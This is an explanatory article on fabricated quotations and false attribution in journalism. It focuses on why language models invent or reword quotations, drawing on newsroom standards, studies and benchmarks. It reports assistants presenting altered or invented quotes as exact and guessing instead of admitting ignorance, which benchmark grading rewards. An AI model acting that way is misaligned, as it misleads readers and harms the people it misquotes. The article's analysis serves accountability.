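# Fabricated quotations and false attribution in AI-assisted journalism and publishing

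## What quotations and bylines tell a reader, and how they can be false

A fabricated quotation is a passage in quotation marks that the person named beside it never said or wrote. False attribution is broader and means crediting words, findings or a whole article to someone who did not produce them or does not exist. Both are old problems in journalism, but since 2023 language models have been a new cause. Reporters, freelancers and authors use these models, and news outlets, trade publications and book publishers have printed material that the models made up and nobody checked. The British trade paper Press Gazette keeps a running list of AI mistakes in journalism, and *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) covers these mistakes at outlets from the Mississippi Free Press to the New York Times.

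A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a program that writes text piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of the text so far. The resulting sentences are fluent and very often true, but a likely sentence can still be false. A false statement that a language model presents as fact is called a hallucination, a word that implies no intent to deceive. Some hallucinations are quotations. In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica printed such quotations and attributed them to the engineer Scott Shambaugh, who disowned them in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

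### What a reader takes on trust

A writer who uses quotation marks is claiming to give the source's exact words, which is how the textbook *Quotes and Attribution* defines a direct quote. The U.S. Supreme Court explained why this matters to readers in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson had sued for libel over quotations in a magazine profile by Janet Malcolm that did not match her tape recordings. The Court wrote that quotation marks generally indicate that the reader has the speaker's own words and not the author's paraphrase. Readers can then form their own view of the speaker and test the author's view against it. A false quotation therefore does more harm than an ordinary slip, because it corrupts the evidence that a sceptical reader would use to check the rest of the piece.

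Whether readers take a quotation as the speaker's exact words depends on context. The Court gave the example of a television reviewer who printed a plainly hypothetical conversation, which no reasonable reader would take for a transcript. A work presented as nonfiction, in a magazine with a reputation for accuracy, gives readers no such sign that the quotations aren't verbatim.

Newsrooms differ on how exact the words must be. Reuters' *Standards & Values*, the news agency's rules for its journalists, calls quotes "sacrosanct." A reporter may delete a redundant word or clause if the sense survives, and may sometimes correct a grammatical error, but may not reword a whole phrase. The STU Writing Centre's *Using Sources in Journalism*, a student guide adapted from the Canadian Press Stylebook, also lets writers remove an "um" or fix a typing error in an email, and asks them to use three dots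 where they omit the middle of a quotation. The guide says a reporter who did not record the words should paraphrase and never rebuild a quotation from memory.

Practice is looser than this. When a student asked whether the Independent newspapers shared the New York Times's rule that every word inside quotation marks must be exactly what the person said, Michael Williams, in *Readers' editor*, would not give an unqualified yes. The Supreme Court observed that interviewers who work from notes often reconstruct what they heard, and that even those with a tape rarely print the full and exact statement. In libel cases, it therefore asked whether a change materially alters the meaning. Translation takes the wording further from what was said. Reuters warns its staff that if a French politician talks to an American newspaper, anyone who translates the printed English back into French will almost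 certainly get the words wrong, so it advises fewer quotes and more reported speech.

Readers expect a paraphrase, or reported speech, to convey the speaker's meaning, and they know that the journalist chose the words. Quotations and paraphrases both come with attribution, a statement of who said, wrote or found something. Reuters explains that people can assess how reliable material is if they know where it came from. An admission about a flood wall, for example, is stronger evidence from the engineer in charge of it than from a passer-by.

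A byline, the author's name on an article, attributes the whole piece to that person. According to Reuters, readers assume that the writer was at the dateline, the place named at the head of a news report. The agency therefore allows a byline only if the writer was there, or if a desk editor wrote up the account of a reporter who was there. More basically, readers take for granted that the named person exists, wrote the article and will answer for it.

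### The kinds of false attribution

After a river breaks through a town's defences, the town's flood engineer might tell a reporter, "We did not plan for a flood this size, and we should have." A fair paraphrase would be that the engineer said the town had not planned for so large a flood and should have. A newspaper might instead print the following.

| Kind | What the newspaper prints | What is false |
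|---|---|---|
| Altered quotation | "We failed to plan for this flood," the engineer said. | The wording |
| Misattribution | "We did not plan for a flood this size, and we should have," the mayor said. | The speaker |
| Wholly fabricated quotation | "I warned the council about that wall for years," the engineer said. | The entire statement |
| Misleading cut | "We did not plan for a flood this size," the engineer said. | The meaning, since the admission has gone |
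| Invented source | "That wall was always going to fail," said Dr Helen Marsh, a river scientist. | Dr Marsh does not exist |
| Invented byline | By Daniel Roe, who has covered rivers for ten years | Daniel Roe does not exist |
| Borrowed byline | An article under the engineer's name | The engineer neither wrote nor approved it |
| Invented work | "As the engineer argued in the book *Rivers and Walls* ..." | The engineer never wrote such a book |

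The altered quotation is the easiest to excuse because it keeps the gist of the original. Still, "failed" is harsher than "did not", and without "a flood this size" a reader can't tell that the town may have planned for smaller floods. The sentence would pass as a slightly rough paraphrase, but the quotation marks make it a mild case of fabricated quotation.

A case is that mild only if the quotation is based on a real statement. Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor in chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, admitted in 2026 that he had summarised reports with AI tools, trusted the summaries, and put words into people's mouths that he should have presented as paraphrases. One of the people he misquoted searched hard for an original statement and replied in *Did I Really Say That?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) that a paraphrase was impossible because the words did not exist. If the essay is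 right, Vandermeersch admitted to a lesser offence than the one he committed.

Misattribution and misleading cuts are hard to catch by comparing text, because every printed word is real and in the right order. A verbatim match, which checks that the quoted words occur in the source in the same form, will pass the engineer's sentence under the mayor's name unless someone also checks who was speaking. It will also pass the shortened sentence, although that now reads as an excuse that the flood was too big for anyone to have foreseen. The Supreme Court noted in *Masson* that an exact quotation out of context can distort meaning even though the speaker used each reported word.

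A real person who is misquoted may read the article and complain, but an invented source can't. Sometimes the supposed employer notices. In June 2026, a writer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, listed on Techdirt five supposed EFF experts whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted within two months. None of them exists. Better-known outlets have also quoted invented experts. *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (Waugh, 2026) exposed one of them.

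An invented byline names an author who doesn't exist, and real magazines have bought articles from such invented freelancers. A borrowed byline puts a living person's name on an article they didn't write, and they may learn of it only when someone mentions it. Names can also be borrowed for less than a whole article. A CJR essay reports that the journalist Julia Angwin is suing the writing-software company Grammarly in a class action, alleging that it used her name and those of dozens of other journalists to suggest to customers that they lent their editing skills to its product. The same essay describes fake citations to invented works by journalists and academics as a growing menace, and its author's research centre at Columbia University as a frequent victim.

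### The path of a story, and where AI tools enter it

A quotation usually reaches print in five stages. A source says or publishes something, the reporter turns it into notes or a transcript, the reporter writes a draft, editors work on it, and the outlet publishes the result. Each person relies on the one before. An editor who sees only the draft cannot tell whether the words in quotation marks came from a recording.

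Journalists now use AI tools at every stage of their work. The most detailed figures come from the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, a broadly representative survey of 1,004 journalists in late 2024, but they are probably too low by now. *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026) reports on a 2026 survey of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets by Cision, a company that serves the public-relations trade. In that survey, 21% said they did not use AI tools, down from 33% a year earlier.

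At the source stage, 22% of the UK journalists used AI for story research at least monthly. People who pitch to journalists also use it, and 53% of Cision's respondents objected to AI-generated pitches and press releases. At the notes stage, 49% of the UK journalists used AI for transcription or captioning and 33% for translation. Fewer used it for drafting, with 16% using it for parts of articles such as headlines and 10% for first drafts. Some newsrooms have since gone much further. Cleveland's Plain Dealer uses AI to draft articles, and Pew Research Center reports that an applicant for a fellowship at the newspaper withdrew after learning that the job involved an AI writing tool and no writing.

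At the editing stage, 30% of the UK journalists used AI for grammar checking or copy-editing at least monthly, and 14% did so every day, more than for any other task. Human editing can miss faulty quotes. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Steven Rosenbaum (2026) reports finding 26 in his own book after five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. At publication, some outlets and platforms add an AI-generated summary to the text. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that, on average, 20% of respondents across nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the past week.

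Abramo finds it somewhat reassuring that most of this is work around the story, which leaves the story itself to people. The Reuters Institute suggests that journalists may favour AI for transcription, translation and copy-editing because errors matter less there. That seems wrong for quotations, because quoted words come from transcripts and translations, and a copy-editing tool that smooths a clumsy sentence can just as easily smooth one inside quotation marks.

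Colleagues may also not know that a journalist has used AI. Story research ranked fourth among the tasks UK journalists said they used AI for themselves, but eighth among those they said their outlet used it for. The Reuters Institute suggests this may be because some journalists do not feel comfortable telling colleagues.

### Fabrication before AI, and the question of intent

Journalists have done all of this without software. According to National Review (2003), Stephen Glass fabricated six articles in The New Republic entirely and parts of 21 others. Jayson Blair of the New York Times invented quotes and stole material from other papers, and Fox News reported that the Times found problems in at least 36 of the 73 articles he wrote in his last six months or so there. His datelines were false as well. According to The Independent, the paper concluded that he was probably at home in New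 York when he was supposedly in West Virginia interviewing the parents of a prisoner of war. iMediaEthics' *Der Spiegel reporter faked interviews, quotes, sources in at least 14 articles* reports that Claas Relotius, who wrote for the German magazine, made up dialogue and quoted people he had never met. One of his prize-winning stories described a Syrian orphan who had buried his mother by hand, but CJR found that the mother was alive and working in a furniture store. A colleague, Juan Moreno, exposed him in 2018, and Relotius said he acted out of fear of failure, according to DW.

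Der Spiegel called that deception intentional and methodical. A hallucinated quotation can reach print without any such plan, when a reporter trusts an AI tool and never checks its output against the source. Such carelessness deserves a milder judgement than fraud, but the journalist is still at fault, because someone who has never seen the original words has no basis for vouching for them. Vandermeersch conceded that his conduct was both careless and wrong. A writer who knows that these tools invent quotations and still prints their output unchecked comes somewhat closer to Blair's fraud.

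A fabricated quotation does much the same harm to the person misquoted whether or not the writer meant to deceive. The Supreme Court described how it can injure someone by attributing a false factual claim to them, such as a confession to a crime, or by making them seem to hold an attitude they do not hold, whether or not the statement itself is true. The Court used the example of John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a reporter had invented the remark, it could have hurt Lennon's reputation however popular the band really was. Readers also believe a damaging statement more readily when it seems to come from the person it damages, because people seldom admit faults they do not have. The mayor in the flood example would suffer in this way whether a reporter lied or a program mixed up two speakers.

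Victims also have to help correct false quotations. The CJR essay describes how its writer spent time hunting for a remark about "immersive knowledge" that she might once have made, and how a Google AI summary sent her to a speech by someone else. Shambaugh worried that the invented lines had already entered the lasting public record, where other programs could pick them up. Journalisten's *Norsk tidning fälls för AI-genererat citat* (2026) reported that Norway's press complaints body ruled against the news site Nettavisen for publishing a quotation that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Anja Bakken Riise, a former head of an environmental group.

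## Why a language model invents quotations from memory

A reporter might ask a chatbot what a town's flood engineer said about the flood wall, without pasting in an interview or an article. Unless the chatbot searches the web, it has to answer from what the model retained from its training text. That usually includes a good deal about flood walls and how engineers talk about them, and perhaps a little about this engineer, but seldom the engineer's actual words. The model can still produce a quotation, and it will probably sound like something the engineer would say.

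### How the words get there

In training, a computer goes through an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next (strictly, the next token, which is a word or piece of a word). The model does not keep an archive of this text, though it can reproduce word for word a passage that occurs hundreds of times, such as the opening of a famous speech. An engineer's remark about a wall in one local news report will have shifted many probabilities slightly towards the way engineers talk about walls, but its exact wording is usually lost.

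Given the reporter's question, the model calculates how likely each possible next word is, picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Suppose it has written that the engineer told the council the wall was a known risk. News stories often follow such a sentence with a quotation, so an opening quotation mark is now a likely continuation. After the mark, "We" is likely, then "knew" or "warned", then words about water levels and budgets. A dozen words later, a closing mark and "the engineer said" become likely. The model does not look for a recording or compare its sentence with one at any step. Journalists use quotation marks to vouch for exact words, but the model produces them because they tend to occur at this point in a news story.

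In a simpler example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". The model had no information about Batkin, but a sentence like that nearly always continues with a sport. The researchers also found that when Haiku writes rhyming verse, it often chooses a rhyme before it starts the line that leads up to it. So a quotation that builds neatly to its point isn't evidence that the model copied it from somewhere.

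### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a statistical explanation for why models make things up. They point out that word-by-word writing can't be the whole explanation, since people also speak one word at a time. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the correct one.

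Their argument starts with the base model, which is what exists after the first stage of training on bulk text and before a company turns it into an assistant. They assume, generously, that every statement in the training text is true. They then use the model to sort a pile of statements, half of them true and half plausible falsehoods, by calling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that sorts the pile badly must also produce falsehoods when it writes, and they prove a minimum:

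error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the pile sorted wrongly) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

The division gives a small number when wrong answers far outnumber right ones. For a birthday, for example, one date is right and 364 are wrong. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. Roughly speaking, if a well-calibrated model gives statements a 70% probability, about 70% of them are true. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score by rescaling its probabilities.

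A model's error rate depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from other facts about them. For arbitrary facts, the minimum error rate depends on how many of them occur exactly once in the training text. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the fish in a net are the only ones of their species in it, the chance that the next fish belongs to a new species is also about a fifth. In the same way, the number of facts that occur once indicates how many others the training text missed. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many documents mention it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Kalai and Vempala, proved an earlier version of this result, which did not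 cover questions put to the model or "I don't know" as an answer.

Kalai and colleagues do not discuss quotations in news stories, but their argument about birthdays seems to apply at least as well to most of them. An engineer's remark to a local paper may appear in a single article, and there are vastly more ways to get its wording wrong than the 364 ways to get a birthday wrong. However, hundreds of papers may reprint a news agency's story, which gives a model many chances to learn a quotation in it. Wording, unlike a birthday, is also partly predictable from a person's job and manner, so a model can invent a convincing quotation but can rarely predict the exact words.

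Real training text also contains false quotations. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, explains that Kalai and Vempala's original framework defines a fact as whatever the source documents contain. By that definition, a model that repeated a newspaper's misquotation would not be hallucinating, even though the quotation is false. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates above their minimum when the training text contains mistakes.

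### Why a guess pays

After the first stage, companies train the base model further to make it a helpful assistant, and they could teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks, or standard tests, that developers use to compare models discourage this. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. On a test that awards one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, more than the zero for admitting ignorance. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, so developers who want to top the rankings have a reason to prefer the one that guesses.

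Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to tell the model so in the question. The question names a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, which doesn't fit its own formula.) The table applies this to a model that has a possible wording for a quotation and could also answer "I don't know" for 0 points.

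| Chance that the wording is right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Without a penalty, the model should always supply the quotation, but with the penalty it should do so only when it is more than 75% sure. A newspaper would want a much stricter rule. If one false quotation cancels out the value of 99 correct ones, the model should supply a quotation only when it is more than 99% sure.

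The argument has limits. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper, calls the work "entirely theoretical", and it includes no experiment showing that training a model under the new scoring rule reduces guessing. The minimum error rate also applies only to well-calibrated base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate. Assistants may no longer be calibrated after further training, so the proof doesn't set a minimum error rate for the chatbots reporters use. The theory also counts any falsehood as one error, whether the model changed a single word or made up a whole speech, though an editor would treat those differently.

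The part about grading matters more for journalism because, if it is right, developers can address the problem. It is a claim about incentives, so it is less certain than the proof.

### When a familiar name switches off the refusal

Assistants sometimes decline to answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, acting as an assistant, which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. To find out what inside the model determined whether it answered or declined, they looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea. They then traced how some features strengthen or weaken others.

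The researchers found that the model declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features seems to become active whenever a user asks the assistant a question, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the refusal, and the model answers "Basketball" when asked about his sport. To test this, the researchers boosted the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, an unfamiliar name. The model stopped refusing and named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

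The system can fail without any such tampering. When the researchers asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, the model declined to name a paper. For Karpathy, the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and they suppressed the refusal even though the model had no reliable answer. When the researchers damped those features strongly enough, the model refused.

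This is worrying for reporters because the people they quote often resemble Karpathy more than Batkin. A mayor or the head of a charity may appear in the training text often enough for the model to recognise the name, but too rarely for it to retain what they said on a given day. If the mechanism works the same way for quotations, the model is more likely to invent quotations for them than for complete unknowns, whose names would leave its refusal in place.

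That is still an inference, since Lindsey and colleagues did not test quotations. They studied one small model from 2024, and their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also had to activate the features much more strongly than the model does in normal use. Switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

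### Matching words and works to people

Researchers can more easily measure how much models have memorized about who said what. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models a quotation and asked for its author, the reverse of asking for someone's words. Their test, AttriBench, has two datasets drawn from a collection of 500,000 quotes. One contains 7,964 quotes by Black and white men and women in equal numbers, and the other contains 7,656 quotes by Black, white, Asian and Latino authors. Well-known authors are easier to identify, so the researchers matched the groups for fame, which they estimated from the number of Google results for each name.

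The researchers tested 11 models. The best, frontier models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, named the right author for only about 25–27% of the quotes in the first dataset and 21–23% in the second. At least six of the other models stayed below 10% on both. The researchers had switched off reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, on every model that allowed it. Reasoning might have raised the scores, and both GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet now have successors.

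The 25–27% measures how well models credit quotations, not what share they would recite correctly. Models would not necessarily do worse at reciting, even though people usually find it harder to recall a line than to recognise it. Kalai and colleagues mention the "reversal curse", in which a model that learned "A is B" in training fails to learn "B is A". A model might therefore fail to name the author of a line and still recite the line when someone asks about the author.

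In AttriBench, every model's accuracy rose with the author's prominence, probably because prominent authors appear more often in the training text. That fits the idea that models learn facts through repetition. Even among equally famous authors, though, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were about ten percentage points more accurate for white men than for any other group in the first dataset. In the second dataset, nine of the 11 models were at least twice as accurate for white authors as for Latino or Asian authors.

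Models also left authors out. When the researchers asked only for a short summary of the context in which a quote was written, GPT-5.1 named nobody for 47% of the quotes by white men and 64% of those by Black women. Berman and colleagues object to the gap between groups, though they do not claim that every summary should name the author. The omission also causes a practical problem, because a writer who copies such a summary has no name to attribute the quote to. When the prompt included the author's name, GPT-5.1 failed to give the right author for fewer than 5% of the quotes in the same dataset.

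References to academic papers also test a model's memory, because a small error in a title or an author's name can make a reference useless. For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields and checked the 69,557 references against three scholarly databases. The share that failed the check ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

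Those figures overstate how much the models made up. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 on how well its title, authors and year matched a real publication, and counted anything under 80 as a hallucination. With a cut-off of 65, the range falls to between 9.3% and 23.8%. In a sample of 75 references that scored between the two cut-offs, 71 were genuine. Of all the references that failed the stricter check, 58% were probably real papers, 31% were corrupted versions of real titles, and only 6%, or about 2.5% of everything the models cited, resembled nothing in the databases. Naser concludes that models mostly distort real references and seldom invent them. If they treat quotations similarly, many false quotations will probably be close to something the person once said, which makes them harder to catch than pure inventions.

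The audit fits the idea that models make more errors on subjects with little training text. All ten models failed more often when Naser asked for recent papers than for classic ones. The failure rate was also lower in AI research, which is plentiful online, than in structural engineering (26.6% against 50.1%). When Naser asked the models about the same topics without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers contained one. A reporter who asks for a summary with three good quotes may likewise prompt the model to write quotations it would otherwise have left out, and a request for summer reading can produce invented book titles.

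Invented references also tend to change from one attempt to the next, as the answers about Kalai's birthday did. References that a model gave in only one of three runs matched a real publication 28.6% of the time, against 88.9% for those that came up in at least two. Most of the models in the audit were small and cheap, and newer versions were not always better. OpenAI's failure rate on the strict check fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, while Anthropic's rose from 48.8% to 56.8% between two versions of Haiku.

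### How often current models guess

The most useful figures for the strongest current models come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The company reports a "hallucination rate" for each model, a name that is easy to misread because the rate excludes correct answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, defines it as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

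In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy it had measured up to then, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%. That rate covers only the 32.8% of questions the model didn't answer correctly. The model gave a wrong answer to 72.6% of those, or about 24 of every hundred questions overall.

The October version dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones. The lowest hallucination rates on it were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Claude Fable 5.1 again had the highest accuracy, at 68%. The test also has a net score, in which a wrong answer cancels out a right one and a refusal doesn't change the score. This is the rule Kalai and colleagues propose, with the threshold set at 50%.

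Developers can evidently reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. This supports the view that guessing comes partly from how companies train their models, although it doesn't show that a change in grading caused the improvement.

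Companies' own figures can look very different. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later 2%. Rates of 2% and 51% for the same model can't be measuring the same thing, so an editor comparing models needs to know what each percentage is a percentage of.

For quotations, how a model behaves when it lacks the answer matters more than its overall accuracy, because no model has retained the exact wording of most remarks. If models behaved the same way with quotations, one with a rate of 4% would nearly always decline to supply a quotation it didn't have, while one with a rate of 51% would make one up about half the time. However, AA-Omniscience does not test quotations, and a model that is cautious about a point of law may be less so when a user asks for a lively quote.

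Web search reduces the problem of invented quotations because the model no longer has to rely on memory. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search lowered hallucination rates, but they warn that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful. If the search does find the interview, the model still has to copy the words correctly.

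## Why quotations change when the model has the source

A reporter can avoid relying on the model's memory by pasting the flood engineer's interview into the chatbot or letting the chatbot find it on the web. This helps a great deal, because the interview becomes part of the text that the model continues, and repeating the engineer's exact sentence is often the most likely continuation. But the model still writes word by word instead of copying the whole sentence at once. After "We did not", the interview makes "plan" very likely, but "prepare" is still possible.

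How likely the model is to copy a quotation exactly depends on the request. If the reporter asks for the engineer's exact words, copying them is the obvious continuation. If the reporter asks for a summary or a more polished draft, the model shortens sentences and replaces clumsy words, as writers of such texts do. It may then put quotation marks around a sentence it has changed. This explanation is an inference from how the models work, but it fits the altered quotations that journalists have collected.

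Even when a model is given the source, it can get a quotation wrong in four ways. It can reword the quotation. It can keep the words but lose track of who said them, so that one person's opinion reads as fact or as someone else's view. It can cite the wrong page. And if the page or file never loaded, it can answer anyway, so that the reporter unknowingly relies on the model's memory.

### Rewording

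Some of the first examples came from the BBC's *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*, published in February 2025. The BBC put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. It asked them to use BBC articles where possible and lifted the blocks that normally keep them off its website. BBC journalists who knew the subjects rated the answers and found significant problems of some kind in 51% of them.

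The journalists also found eight quotations that an assistant had changed or that did not appear in the article it cited. None came from ChatGPT. The BBC describes these as 13% of the quotes, but it divided the eight by the 62 responses that contained quotations. A response can contain several, so the true share of faulty quotations may be lower.

A larger study followed in October 2025. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC brought together 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages. They asked the free versions of the same four assistants 30 shared questions, with a request to use the broadcaster's own reports where possible. According to BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 1,053 of the 2,709 responses included a direct quotation, and journalists found significant problems with the quotations in 12% of those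 responses. The figure was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least.

The two studies give several of the altered quotations alongside the originals.

| Speaker | Words in the source | Words in the assistant's quotation | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The family of the singer Liam Payne | "kind, funny and brave soul" | "kind, loving, and brave soul" | Perplexity |
| Sharon Graham, leader of the Unite union | "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation" | "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation" | Perplexity |
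| The European Parliament, on Türkiye | membership criteria "are not up for negotiation" | membership criteria "remain unmet" | Perplexity |
| Justin Trudeau, on US tariffs | "a very stupid thing to do" | "stupid trade war" | ChatGPT |

The change to the Payne family's statement is small, but a family that chose the word "funny" might well mind. Graham's sentence kept the sum of money but lost most of its original wording. Changing "savage" to "drastic" replaced a union leader's language with a word that could come from a consultant's report. The meaning also changed, because an employer can mitigate a pay cut by phasing it in, without compensating anyone. Perplexity turned the European Parliament's statement of principle into a judgment on Türkiye.

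A model can also create a false quotation by putting a reporter's words inside the quotation marks with the speaker's, as ChatGPT may have done with Trudeau. Several outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, quoting only that one word. The evaluator at Radio-Canada, the Canadian public broadcaster's French service, thought this was probably the source of ChatGPT's mistake.

Models also correct the grammar of quotations. A speaker on a satirical Radio France programme said "c'était pas", the everyday spoken form of "it wasn't". Gemini changed this to the present tense and to standard written French, and added "non, non" at the end.

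Models can also invent whole quotations when they have the sources. Perplexity's answer about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors contained two more quotations, attributed to Unite and the city council, that BBC journalists could not find in the cited articles or anywhere else. Perplexity listed the altered quotation from Graham and the invented one from the council under the heading "Key Quotes".

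### Copying on request

The broadcasters did not ask the assistants for exact words, so their results don't show how well a model can copy when a user insists on it. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in medicine to find out whether a busy clinician could check a model's answer from the quotations beside it, without opening another document.

The researchers used four American guidelines, on blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. A language model wrote 222 questions, three for each of 74 passages: a plain question, one about an imaginary patient and one about how to discuss the matter with a patient. Another model selected the relevant sections for each question. The researchers then gave the same sections to 14 models from six companies and told them to follow every clinical claim with a short verbatim quotation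 from one of the sections.

A program searched for each quotation in the section that the model had named. It ignored differences in capitals, spacing and similar formatting, and allowed cuts marked with three dots. All 1,065 quotations from Claude Opus 5 passed, 99.5% of them as exact matches. Three small models had lower pass rates, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 69.0%, GPT-4.1-mini at 66.2% and GLM-4.7-Flash at 78.8%. The remaining ten models scored between 94.5% and 100%.

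So most recent models can copy almost perfectly if instructed to. Zhang and colleagues then had a model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judge whether each claim's quotations supported every point in it. In the table, the first column of figures is a share of all the quotations a model gave, and the other two are shares of all the claims it made.

| Model | Quotations that matched the source | Claims with a matching quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations |
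|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Opus 5 copied quotations without error, but most of its claims still lacked full support. Of the 401 claims that had a matching quotation but not full support, 347 added a detail that was missing from the quotation. In one answer, Opus 5 advised that a pregnant patient should hear about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation". The quotation recommended telling the patient about the aspirin, but did not mention when to start it. Another 40 claims were stronger than the quotation, as when "should" becomes "must".

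Most of the missing evidence was in the sections Opus 5 had been given. When the researchers had DeepSeek V4 Flash search those sections, the share of supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Opus 5 had mostly drawn on the guidelines but quoted too little of them. It also wrote long sentences, which need more evidence. Among claims with a matching quotation, it fully supported 59.3% of those under 25 words and 28.1% of those with 35 words or more. Length was only part of the reason, though, since GPT-5.4 reached 72.1% on the longest claims. A prompt that explicitly asked for quotations covering every point improved support for most models, while copying accuracy stayed about the same.

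The 37.1% figure is approximate, since two repeat runs gave 43.4% and 43.2%. The judging model agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases, but both annotators had co-written the paper. The researchers describe their test as close to a best case, because the guidelines contained the answer to every question.

The finding about copying probably carries over to news, since copying a sentence is the same task in any subject. A newspaper that gives a capable model the full text of a speech and asks for exact words can expect to get them nearly every time. Interview transcripts may be harder, because people break off, repeat themselves and make grammatical mistakes, which gives a model more to tidy than the edited prose of medical guidelines. The test also could not detect quotations attributed to the wrong person, because guidelines have no speakers.

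A quotation can be exact without fully supporting the claim it accompanies, and this matters at least as much in journalism. A news story might claim that the flood engineer admitted to ignoring two warnings, then quote the engineer as saying, "We did not plan for a flood this size, and we should have." The quotation is exact but contains nothing about warnings. Readers would still take it as proof, and an editor who checked only the quoted words against the transcript would approve the sentence.

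A much smaller test suggests how much the instruction matters. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, Chen and Ou (2026) had models turn parent-teacher interviews into education plans for children with special needs, with a quotation from the parent for each concern. They asked for concerns drawn from the parent's own words but did not tell the models to copy those words exactly.

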